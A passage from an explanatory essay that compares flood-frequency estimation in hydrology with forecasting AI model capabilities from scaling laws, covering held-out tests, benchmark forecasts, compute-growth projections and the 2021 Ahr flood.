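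*Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) compared models on real floods from 498 American basins. In the hardest test, the models were trained on years in which the largest flood had a return period of five years or less, and tested on years with rarer floods. An LSTM predicted the peaks better than the Sacramento model, a conventional model trained on the same years. Forcing the LSTM to conserve mass made its predictions of extreme events worse.

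*Corrigendum to “Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events”* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) fixed a date error that had put some data in the wrong set. The corrected results are less favorable to the networks. All three models lost accuracy at a similar rate as floods became rarer, though both networks still beat the Sacramento model on every measure. The US National Water Model, which simulates the physical processes, did best on floods with return periods of 25 years or more. That comparison isn't fair, because the model's developers had calibrated it without leaving out the extreme years.

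Water is conserved, but forcing a model to obey that law can make its predictions worse because rainfall records are often wrong. If the recorded rain is too low, a model that has to conserve it can't produce the flood that followed, whereas an unconstrained network can learn to correct the error. Baste and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem in four basins, where the hybrid got the timing of the flow right but the error in its total kept growing. Frame and colleagues point out more generally that a constraint can only narrow the range of functions a network can represent, so it helps only if it leads training to a better function.

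The two studies also tested different kinds of extrapolation. Frame and colleagues withheld each basin's rare floods from training, but their network learned from all the basins together. A two-year flood in a wet basin can be larger, relative to the basin's area, than a 50-year flood in a dry one, so many of the test floods were probably within the range of the pooled data. Baste and colleagues used rainfall at or beyond the most extreme in their training data. Physical structure seems to matter most under those conditions, and it can reduce accuracy closer to the training data.

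### Deriving the slope of a scaling law

Conservation of mass and energy applies to a flood of any size, but no equally well-established law links compute to capability. AI researchers have tried to find substitutes, including theories that explain a scaling law's exponent. If such a theory were right, a developer could calculate the exponent instead of fitting it to data, and might also know when it would change.

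Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt so far in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They say that no earlier theory could predict the exponent for a modern language model trained on real text. Their theory uses two properties of the text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more preceding tokens. With n preceding tokens, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its floor by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows, which they describe as n^(−β).

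A training set of P tokens gives only a noisy estimate of these correlations, with noise of about P^(−1/2). The network can't learn from a correlation weaker than the noise. The longest useful context, n*, is therefore the distance at which the two are equal:

$$(n^*)^{-\beta} = P^{-1/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^* = P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

More training text lets the network use a longer context, which reduces its uncertainty about the next token. Substituting n* into the formula for uncertainty gives the scaling law:

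$$L - E \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ at 0.325 for a collection of simple stories written by AI. If β were, say, 0.8, the exponent would be 0.20, and ten times as much text would cut the part of the loss above the floor by 37%. They found that the predicted slopes closely matched the measured ones for these stories and for Wikipedia articles, across more than one network design.

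This is an advance over fitting the exponent to the losses, but it covers only part of what a forecaster needs. The theory applies when the amount of text limits the model, rather than its size or the compute. It gives the slope but not the floor, the constant that causes the most trouble in extrapolation. It also assumes that the network quickly learns to use any context within reach well, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false for shallow networks. Both γ and β come from power laws fitted to text over a limited range of distances, and estimating γ requires training a network first.

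Other theories lead to a power law in different ways. Zhao and Ren describe one in which text contains a long list of features, from common to very rare, and a model learns each feature the first time it sees it. The r-th most common feature occurs with a probability proportional to r^(−ζ), and not knowing it adds an error proportional to r^(−β) (this β is a new constant). The error from features not yet seen then falls as D^(−(β−1)/ζ), where D is the number of examples. If the list is finite, the power law ends once the model has seen nearly everything on it, and the remaining error falls exponentially.

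Zhao and Ren also describe a geometric theory in which a larger model divides the space of possible inputs into smaller cells. In its simplest version, halving the upper limit on the error takes 2^d times as many parameters, where d is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. With ten dimensions, it takes about 1,000 times as many parameters.

We can't tell from a straight line on logarithmic axes which of these mechanisms is at work. Yet the mechanism determines what would change the slope, such as better coverage of rare subjects in the feature theory or a simpler representation of the data in the geometric one. Cagnetta and colleagues also note that experiments on random walks have produced power-law scaling from data with no obvious power law. A hydrologist who sees a slope of 1.67 can check whether the channel is wide and shallow, but an AI developer has no agreed feature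 to look for.

### From compute to loss to test scores

Developers usually care more about a model's score on a task than about its loss. Because scores can jump, one approach is to predict the loss from compute, then the score from the loss.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method for Llama 3. Meta trained small models with up to 10^22 operations and extrapolated the relation between compute and the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the share of questions answered correctly. The largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so the extrapolation factor was 3,800.

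For the second curve, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models. Some of these were trained with much more compute than the small Llama 3 models, so they gave points higher up the curve. This partly resembles the conveyance-slope method, because evidence from elsewhere covers part of the relation and leaves less to extrapolate. But the conveyance-slope method surveys the same channel the flood will flow through, whereas Llama 2 was trained on different text from Llama 3. Meta's approach works only if models with the same loss get about the same score regardless of how they reached that loss.

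An error in the predicted loss also carries over into the score, and its effect depends on the steepness of the curve. Take a test with four options per question, on which a model that guesses gets 25%. Suppose that accuracy is

$$0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{10(L - 0.5)}}$$

An error of 0.05 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by 9 percentage points in the middle of the curve, where L is 0.5, but by about 2 points near the top, where accuracy is about 96%. Forecasts are therefore least reliable for the tasks on which models are improving fastest.

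Later work changed this two-step method. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) predicted the loss from the number of parameters and the number of tokens separately, so the method can cover models trained on far more text than the 20-token rule suggests. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) dropped the intermediate loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute. It reported better extrapolation, because errors no longer built up over two steps. An intermediate quantity is useful only if it is easier to predict than the final one and closely tied to it.

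### Pooling many families of models

A developer can also learn from models other companies have trained, much as a hydrologist may estimate a missing flood peak from neighbouring gauges. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using benchmark scores from about 100 public models. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and a single combination of them accounted for about 80% of the variation between models.

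Within each family of models, capability measured this way rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Some families got more capability from the same compute than others, so each had its own line. Ruan and colleagues then used a shared S-shaped curve to predict scores on harder tasks from the combined measure. Pooling data across families greatly extends its range, because one company's large models help define a curve that another company has observed only at its lower end.

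*Sloth* (Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) assumes that model families differ in their starting efficiency but gain equally from additional scale, so results from one small model are enough to estimate a new family's curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, even if few of the models were evaluated on the same benchmarks.

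Pooling is limited because it covers only the training methods developers have already tried. Neighbouring rivers obey the same physics, but a new family of models may improve with compute at a different rate from any earlier one, and the pooled data can't rule that out.

### Forecasting from the growth of compute

A forecaster can model one of a trend's causes instead of projecting the trend from the date alone. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did this for METR's time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They modeled the effect of compute because they doubted that it would keep growing at its recent rate until 2030.

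In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may become harder to find. When compute grows steadily, the model settles into these relations between growth rates:

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \varepsilon\,(g_{\text{training}} + g_{\text{algorithms}}), \qquad g_{\text{algorithms}} = k\,g_{\text{experiments}}$$

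Here ε is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more effective compute, and k measures how strongly growth in experiments improves the algorithms. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate g, the horizon grows at the rate ε(1 + k)g. Halving g halves the horizon's growth rate, so its doubling time would go from 7 months to 14.

Whitfill and colleagues combined this with OpenAI's forecast of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They project a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues unchanged. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% one and more of its growth to one month has to happen after the slowdown begins.

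Most of this depends on ε and k staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues point out that horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, though any two quantities that grow exponentially have a constant ratio between their growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. They therefore looked for separate evidence in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic axes, horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line that flattened somewhat for the largest models. A single slope for all 30 data points explained about 91% of the variation. Adjusting for how compute was split between parameters and data raised this to 95%, though some flattening remained.

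Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families and because they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them on METR's tasks. If the flattening is real, a slowdown in compute matters more. Allowing for the flattening increased the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

The model also assumes that compute, not researchers, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out a future in which AI systems do the research and improve their successors without additional compute. Growth in the number of human researchers alone makes little difference to the result. If it continued while the growth of compute halved, the horizon's growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

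Progress has already outpaced the forecast. With a doubling time of seven months, a one-week horizon comes about 14 months before a one-month horizon, so the trend alone implied a one-week horizon around 2028. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra was reported to be able to finish a working week's task, although that figure is based on a newer set of tasks.

The faster growth is also a problem for a constant ratio. METR's doubling time since 2023 is a third shorter than over its whole record, so horizons have grown about 1.5 times as fast. If the model were right, compute growth would have sped up by the same factor. But growth in frontier training compute has hardly changed, from an estimated four- to fivefold a year in 2024 to about fivefold in November 2026. Spending on experiments may have grown faster than spending on training, in which case the model could still be right. Otherwise, something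 besides compute has been driving the trend, and a slowdown in compute could delay progress by less than Whitfill and colleagues project.

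## Testing a scaling law on larger runs held back from the fit

Physics, theory and data from other models can make an extrapolation more plausible, but a forecaster has to compare it with data held out of the fit to find out whether it works. The choice of held-out data largely determines what the comparison can show.

### Fitting on dry years and testing on wet ones

Many hydrologists use models that calculate a river's flow from rainfall. They routinely check these models with a split-sample test, in which they divide the record into two periods, adjust the model to fit one and compare its output with the other. If the weather was similar in both periods, a good result shows only that the model works in similar weather.

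The hydrologist Vít Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed harder tests for harder tasks. A split-sample test is enough for a model that will extend one river's record in an unchanged climate. A model for a river with no gauge has to pass a proxy-basin test, in which hydrologists fit it on one river and test it on another nearby. A model for changing conditions has to pass a differential split-sample test, in which the test period differs from the fitting period in the way the future will differ from the past. For a wetter climate, hydrologists would fit the model on dry years and test it on wet ones. The hardest test changes both the river and the climate. Refsgaard and Knudsen (1996), in *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models*, applied a scheme based on this one to three models of river basins in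 Zimbabwe.

Klemeš said the scheme organized standard techniques and contained no original ideas. He also considered complete success necessary, but not sufficient, for trusting a model.

A random split is the weakest test of an extrapolation. If a hydrologist draws the test years at random, most will fall within the range of the years used for the fit, so the test measures interpolation. The flexible methods that beat the Chinchilla formula passed a test of this kind, with test runs scattered among the runs used for fitting. Frame and colleagues came much closer to a differential test when they trained networks on years with ordinary floods and tested them on years with rarer ones.

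### The dispute over Google's flood model

Google uses a long short-term memory network to publish flood forecasts for more than 80 countries. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reported that the network's forecasts of extreme floods on rivers without gauges, made up to five days ahead, were at least as reliable as same-day estimates from GloFAS, the European Union's global flood system.

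At a conference in late 2025, Razavi, Li and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Importance of scientific rigour in validating machine learning models* that flaws in the evaluation had substantially inflated the model's apparent skill. They published the full analysis the following February in *When are AI models ready for deployment?* (Li, Razavi and colleagues, 2026), where they scored Google's published output for 5,065 river basins differently.

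Li and colleagues changed two of the rules for scoring flood forecasts. Nearing and colleagues had calculated the size of a 10-year flood separately for the real river and for the model, and counted a hit if each exceeded its own threshold. Suppose the real 10-year flood at a gauge is 1,000 cubic metres per second, but the model underestimates flows there and its own 10-year flood is 700. If the river reaches 1,050 and the model predicts 720, this counts as a hit under Nearing and colleagues' rule. Li and colleagues applied the observed threshold of 1,000 to the model as well, which makes the same forecast a miss. They also required the predicted and actual floods to fall on the same day, where Nearing and colleagues had allowed two days either way.

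Li and colleagues then extended the scoring to 50-year and 100-year floods, since the original results had stopped at 10-year floods. Only about 260 of the basins had a 100-year flood on record, so they pooled the events from all basins. These are the results for same-day estimates:

| Return period | Floods detected, Google's rules | Alarms that were correct, Google's rules | Floods detected, stricter rules | Alarms that were correct, stricter rules |
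|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 32% | 6% | 7% |
| 50 years | 21% | 21% | 5% | 2% |
| 100 years | 14% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Even under Google's rules, the model's detection rate for 100-year floods was less than half its rate for 10-year floods. A test that stopped at 10-year floods could not have shown this drop. But changing the scoring rules made an even bigger difference, cutting the detection rate for 10-year floods from 34% to 6%.

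Each set of rules suits a different use. Google's thresholds test whether the model recognizes a flow as unusual for that river. On a river with no gauge, a warning service can hardly do more, because nobody knows the true threshold. Li and colleagues accept that such thresholds have legitimate uses, but point out that officials planning an evacuation also need to know the size of the flood. The same-day rule seems harsh for daily data, because a flood predicted for late Monday that arrives early on Tuesday counts as both a miss and a false alarm. But on a small, steep river, a two-day error makes a warning useless.

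The choice of threshold greatly changed the apparent skill of Google's model, but the model still beat GloFAS with either kind. Li and colleagues consider GloFAS a weak benchmark because regional models often do better on their own rivers.

Google's researchers gave Li and colleagues feedback on a draft, but they don't appear to have published a direct reply. In April 2026, they released an evaluation of the model's second version, *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026), which scored how well it reproduced daily flow from 2016 to 2023 but didn't score floods separately. For each test year, they removed that year and the years on either side from training, because the model reads a full year of past weather. This keeps test data from leaking into training, but it isn't a differential test because it holds out years by date rather than by the size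 of their floods.

Their results show how much smaller a measured improvement can be on a harder test. On rivers whose gauges had supplied training data from other years, the second version's forecasts six days ahead were about as good as the first version's same-day estimates. On rivers withheld from training, the second version's forecasts were that good only up to one day ahead.

Reviewers questioned both figures in the open discussion of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*. Dai Yamazaki pointed out that some rivers might have been new to the first version but not to the second, in which case part of the six-day gain would come from having local data. Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz noted that the first version was tested on unfamiliar rivers using a random split, which leaves neighbouring rivers in the training data and tends to inflate a model's scores. This could make the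 second version's one-day gain look too small. They also asked for scores on flood peaks, missed floods and false alarms.

### Holding back the largest training runs

In a test of a scaling law, the largest runs correspond to the wet years in a flood record. A developer sorts the runs by compute, fits the curve to those up to a cutoff and predicts the rest, without changing the formula after seeing their results. The errors show how quickly the forecast gets worse as the extrapolation factor grows. The developer can get more tests from the same runs by moving the cutoff. With runs from 10^18 to 10^22 operations, a cutoff at 10^20 gives tests at factors of 10 and 100, and a cutoff at 10^21 gives another test at a factor of 10.

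Holding back the largest run is better than a random split, as the earlier example shows. In that example, the curve has a floor of 1.5 and the runs use 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times the smallest run's compute. Suppose a developer wrongly assumes there is no floor and fits a straight line on logarithmic axes. If a random split holds out the second run, the line misses it by 2%, which could be mistaken for noise. If the developer holds back the largest run instead, the line misses it by 4%, and the error keeps growing at larger scales. The table also includes the curve with a floor of 1.8, which fits the first three runs almost perfectly.

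| Extrapolation factor | True loss | Straight line, no floor | Curve with a floor of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.03 | 1.94 (4% too low) | 2.08 (2% too high) |
| 100 | 1.88 | 1.68 (10% too low) | 1.97 (5% too high) |
| 1,000 | 1.77 | 1.46 (18% too low) | 1.90 (8% too high) |

If repeated runs differ by about 1%, the test at a factor of 10 shows that the straight line is wrong but might not show that the floor is wrong. At a factor of 100, an error of 5% in loss corresponds to a much larger error in compute, because the true curve reaches a loss of 1.97 with less than a quarter of the compute. Developers should therefore report the error in compute as well as in loss.

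### Forecasts of loss

The best-known test is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss, in its 2023 technical report. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and the final loss on OpenAI's internal code was close to the curve. The report plots the result with compute in multiples of GPT-4's, but gives no percentage error.

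This is a much longer extrapolation than the particle-physics test, but that test is easier to judge because its errors are public. In October 2026, Zholus and colleagues described their curve for robot models as the first scaling law with verified extrapolation for that type of network. Public tests on frontier-sized language models have been rare since GPT-4, so the strongest evidence about loss at that scale is more than three years old.

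### Forecasts of test scores

Loss is easier to forecast than benchmark performance. Still, Meta's two-step forecast for the largest Llama 3 model, which also used results from the older Llama 2 models, only slightly underestimated the model's performance on a benchmark of science questions. But that is one benchmark, and results across many tasks are less encouraging.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They asked how often a model's score followed a smooth trend as its loss fell, using the formula

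$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where y is the score, x is the loss on a fixed set of text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, followed it closely. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be useful.

The trends also depended on details of the experiment. Ten of the tasks appeared in a study by Magnusson and colleagues, and Lourie and colleagues highlight three whose trends differed between the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. On one reading task, measuring the loss on computer code instead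 of web text reversed which of two training datasets seemed better.

The researchers measured how closely the points followed a curve, not how far a prediction missed, so the 39% isn't a success rate for forecasts. A task with a sudden jump counts as irregular even if a forecaster could have predicted the jump using the right S-shaped curve. A close fit on the other tasks also doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. But 39% is low enough that a developer should check each task separately before relying on its trend.

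One cause of the irregularity may be changes in training data. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues cite a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss. This held across model sizes, network designs and ways of splitting text into tokens. A curve fitted to one family of models could therefore fail on a family trained on different text, even if it predicts larger members of the first family well.

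In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues found errors of this kind. They trained a small network, NeuNeu, to forecast language models' scores on 66 tasks. It learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For each new run, NeuNeu received the first 20% of the scores and predicted the rest, extrapolating by a factor of at most five.

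The tests became progressively harder, much like Klemeš's. The easiest used runs that differed only in their random starting point, and another used runs on a dataset withheld from training. The hardest used other families of models, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and one model that wasn't a pure transformer.

Hu and colleagues compared NeuNeu with a scaling law that allows a break and with the standard method, a logistic curve that predicts score from loss. Both formulas had about four times as much error on the new families as on the easiest test, even though they were given the true future loss. Averaged over all the tests, NeuNeu's error was 1.99 percentage points and the logistic curve's was 3.56. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the logistic curve's error was 3.6 points, compared with 3.9 for using the training runs' average score as the prediction.

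The comparison is somewhat uneven because NeuNeu used the new model's early scores and the formulas did not. A hydrologist with a few measurements at a new gauge would shift the old curve to fit them. Adjusting the formulas to fit the early scores in a similar way would probably have narrowed the gap.

NeuNeu also gave an 80% range for each forecast. These ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were nearly the right width. It correctly predicted which of two models would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the logistic curve. That makes it useful for comparing designs, but the tests don't show how well it would forecast runs a thousand times larger.

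### Forecasts of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a different formula because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues fitted their S-shaped curve to the pass rate R on mathematics problems as a function of compute C:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers held 1,000 problems out of training and had the model attempt each one 16 times at every check. They left about the first 1,500 hours of processor time out of the fit because including them made the curve unstable.

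The largest test, measured in processor-hours, used a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of training and continued to 100,000, and the later results followed the curve closely. In a second test, on a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours and continued to 45,000, again with a close match.

These are extrapolation factors of 2 and 2.8, and the held-out points come from later in the same run, not from a bigger one. A model at 60,000 hours differs only slightly from the same model at 50,000, so large surprises are unlikely. The levelling-off makes the test easier still. If B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 hours, the model has 83% of its total gain at 50,000 hours and 91% at 100,000, so a forecast of no further improvement would be off by only about 8% of the total gain.

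Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3. A developer planning a similar increase would have to extrapolate well beyond the range of these tests.

The tests were more useful for choosing between methods. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings, and the fitted curves could show this before the developer paid for the full run. In one case, calculating the network's last layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. The forecasts worked for methods that trained stably, but some alternatives became unstable after about 4,000 hours, and the curve doesn't predict when that will happen.

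### How far a passed test reaches

Passing the test supports forecasts for models of the same family, trained in the same way, that extrapolate about as far as the test did. If a curve correctly predicts a run at ten times the fitted range, a developer has good reason to use it for another tenfold step. The result gives little support for a forecast at a thousand times the range, because the error from a slightly wrong floor can grow over the two additional orders of magnitude. The trend could also break beyond the held-back run with almost no sign of it in the test.

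AI developers can test a scaling law beyond the range of their pilot runs by training a larger model. A hydrologist who wants to test a rating curve against a 100-year flood has to wait for one, with about a 10% chance of seeing it in the next decade. Suppose the final model will take 10^25 operations and the largest pilot run took 10^22. Test runs at 10^23 and 10^24 would together use 11% of the final run's compute. They would test the scaling law at 10 and 100 times the compute of the largest pilot run. After adding both to the fit, the developer would have to extrapolate by only a factor of 10 to reach the final run.

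For a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, 11% is tens of millions, so a developer may prefer to skip a step. Test runs also help only if the developer trains them the same way as the final model. Even then, the developer can't check the forecast for the final model until it has paid for that run.

### Whether the published successes are typical

Outsiders can't commission a frontier-sized training run, so they depend on what developers publish. Developers have obvious reasons to publish accurate forecasts and withhold the rest. Suppose 20 developers each forecast the loss of a large model, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. About three of the forecasts will be within 1% by luck. If only those three are published, the method will look at least five times as accurate as it is.

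Nobody knows how many failed forecasts went unreported. The known cases suggest some selective reporting, because success is much more common in papers that present one forecast or one method than in papers that examine a whole set of tasks. Part of that difference must come from what the papers predict, since loss is easier to predict than test scores. The particle-physics study reported all five of its larger runs, but GPT-4's loss is a single case chosen by the company that made the forecast.

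A developer can remove most of this doubt by publishing its forecast before the run starts and then publishing the result, even if the forecast was wrong. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions of its models' capabilities before training them and hoped other developers would do the same.

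## Estimating events rarer than any on record

Hydrologists with a 50-year record cannot check an estimate of the 1,000-year flood by holding out part of that record, because the estimate depends on the shape of a curve where there is no data. AI developers have the same problem with failures too rare to appear in testing.

### From yearly peaks to a 1,000-year flood

Hydrologists often fit the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to a gauge's yearly peaks:

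$$F(x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

F(x) is the probability that a year's largest flood is no bigger than x. The location μ sets the size of a typical yearly flood, and the scale σ sets how much the floods vary from year to year. The shape ξ controls the tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/σ)), the Gumbel distribution, whose tail falls off exponentially. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, in which very large floods are more likely, and a negative ξ puts an upper limit on flood size.

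Setting F(x) to 1 − 1/T and solving for x gives the size of the T-year flood:

$$x_T = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(-\ln\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right]$$

If the location is 100 and the scale is 30, in any unit of discharge, and the shape is 0.2, the 100-year flood can be calculated as follows. −ln(0.99) is 0.01005, which raised to the power −0.2 gives 2.509, so the flood is 100 + (30/0.2) × (2.509 − 1), or about 326. The table compares this curve with a Gumbel curve that has the same location and scale.

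| Return period | Flood with shape 0 | Flood with shape 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 111 | 111 | 1.00 |
| 10 years | 168 | 185 | 1.11 |
| 100 years | 238 | 326 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 years | 307 | 547 | 1.78 |

The curves match for ordinary years but differ by 78% on the 1,000-year flood. They differ far more in return period. A flood of 547 is expected once in 1,000 years on the heavier-tailed curve, but about once in three million years on the Gumbel curve.

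A hydrologist can hardly distinguish a shape of 0 from a shape of 0.2 using a short record. In 30 years, they should expect about one flood above 200 if the shape is 0 and about two if it is 0.2. But even with a shape of 0, there is a 28% chance of two or more. The standard error of a fitted shape near zero is about 0.1 with 50 years of data, and halving it would take a 200-year record.

The GEV has a theoretical justification. The largest of many independent values from one distribution tends, after rescaling, towards one of three types of distribution, and the GEV formula covers all three. But the theory doesn't give the value of the shape parameter. Its conditions also may not hold for floods, because a river may have only a few separate floods in a year, and different kinds of weather may cause them.

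### Klemeš against the fitted tail

Klemeš, the hydrologist who had proposed the harder tests for rainfall models, was scathing about this practice. In *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions. I* (2000), he attacked the claim that increasingly refined mathematics had made the extrapolated tails more credible, arguing that they were no better than those hydrologists had drawn by empirical methods 50 years earlier. In the companion paper, *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions. II*, he criticized several "theoretically based" methods and the myths they had generated.

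The complaint is, in effect, that the fitted tail has no basis in hydrology. None of the formula's three constants describes a storm, a soil or a valley. Most of the peaks in any record are small floods, so they largely determine the fit, although the weather that causes them may have little in common with the weather that causes a disaster. A close fit is also weak evidence that the tail is right, because any set of peaks forms a rising curve once sorted by size, and a formula with three adjustable constants can follow most rising curves closely.

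Koutsoyiannis, who studied the statistics of extreme rainfall, quoted Klemeš's criticism in 2004 and agreed that estimates of hydrological extremes were still highly uncertain. Hydrologists can still learn something about tails from data collected in many places. Several studies have found that floods have heavier tails than the Gumbel distribution, so an engineer who assumes a shape parameter of zero will tend to underestimate the largest floods. An engineer who rejects the fitted curve still has to choose a flood to design for.

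### Other rivers and older floods

Hydrologists deal with a short record mainly by looking for more information, for example from a group of similar rivers. They divide each river's peaks by the size of its typical yearly flood and fit one distribution to the pooled results. They then multiply the values from that distribution by the typical yearly flood of the river in question to get its discharges.

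Ten rivers with 40 years of data each provide 400 peaks. If these were independent, pooling would cut the standard error of the shape parameter from about 0.12 to 0.04, which is small enough to distinguish 0 from 0.2. The real gain is smaller because one storm often floods several neighbouring rivers. Pooling also assumes that the rivers share a shape parameter, so a river unlike the others can get a badly wrong estimate. *Discussion of "Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions, I and II"* (Reed, 2002) cites a standard text on regional methods and earlier work on how to choose the regions.

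The US guideline also uses information about nearby rivers. *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), known to hydrologists as Bulletin 17C, sets out the procedure for federal planning. It uses the log-Pearson Type III distribution instead of the GEV, and the skew of that distribution plays much the same role as the GEV's shape. According to USGS, the guideline applies to gauges with at least ten years of data, provided that the hydrologist also has a good regional value for the skew or can extend the record using other gauges. It excludes rivers appreciably altered by reservoirs, changes in the watershed or a changing flood distribution.

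Bulletin 17C also lets hydrologists use evidence of floods from before the gauge existed. Its fitting method accepts ranges and limits as data, including historical, geological and botanical evidence, according to *USGS Publishes Bulletin 17C, “Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency”*, a notice from ASFPM, the US association of floodplain managers. Suppose a gauge has run for 50 years, and a town's chronicles show that the river reached the church steps twice in the 150 years before that. The hydrologist has two rough measurements of large floods. The other 148 years also provide data, because the largest flood in each year stayed below the steps.

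### The Ahr in July 2021

The official flood estimate for the Ahr, in western Germany, left out such evidence. The continuous record at the Altenahr gauge began in 1946, and its highest flow before July 2021 was 236 cubic metres per second, in June 2016, according to *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023), an article in the yearbook Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler. The 100-year flood calculated from the measurements was 241 cubic metres per second.

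In July 2021, a flood on the river Ahr killed 134 people in the valley and destroyed the gauge before the water peaked. Researchers later used high-water marks to estimate a peak of 1,000 to 1,200 cubic metres per second, four to five times the 100-year flood.

The Ahr had flooded on a similar scale before. In 2014, Roggenkamp and Herget published discharge estimates for several old floods, calculated from flood marks and reconstructed cross-sections of the valley. They estimated about 500 cubic metres per second for the flood of June 1910. Their estimate for the flood of July 1804 was for a village downstream. Adjusted to Altenahr, it is about 1,090, with a range of 850 to 1,440. The official statistics used only the gauge record, so they left these floods out.

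Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022), in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, fitted a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to the 74 yearly peaks from 1946 to 2019, then fitted another after adding five floods from 1804 to 1920. To fill the years between the old floods, they drew at random from the smaller measured peaks. They drew the discharge of each old flood from its range of uncertainty and repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times.

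| | Gauge record only | With historical floods (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 100-year flood (m³/s) | 227 | 315 (269–365) |
| 1,000-year flood (m³/s) | 322 | 609 (465–795) |
| Return period of a flood of 1,090 m³/s | over 100 million years | 8,663 years (2,645–58,731) |

Including the old floods in the fit raised the estimated size of the 100-year flood by 39% and nearly doubled that of the 1,000-year flood. It also cut the estimated return period of a flood like the one in 2021 by a factor of more than 10,000. The 2021 flood was not used in the fit with the old floods or the one without them, so hydrologists could have made much the same correction before it happened.

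Nothing in the gauge record gave the error away. Vorogushyn and colleagues describe the first fit as very good, as Klemeš might have predicted. The history did contradict it. German authorities also map an extreme flood, which on the Ahr they set at 1.26 times the 100-year flood. On the first fit, that flood is 286 cubic metres per second and has a return period of 419 years, yet the river exceeded it three times between 1804 and 2021. The chance of that would be about 2%. (It is really somewhat higher, because the period begins and ends with a disaster, which makes such floods look more frequent than they are.)

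The corrected return period is probably still much too long. Two floods of roughly 1,090 came within 218 years, which would be unlikely if such floods came once every 8,663 years on average. In the second fit, the floods of 1804 and 1910 both lie outside the 90% band, because the many smaller floods still largely determine the curve.

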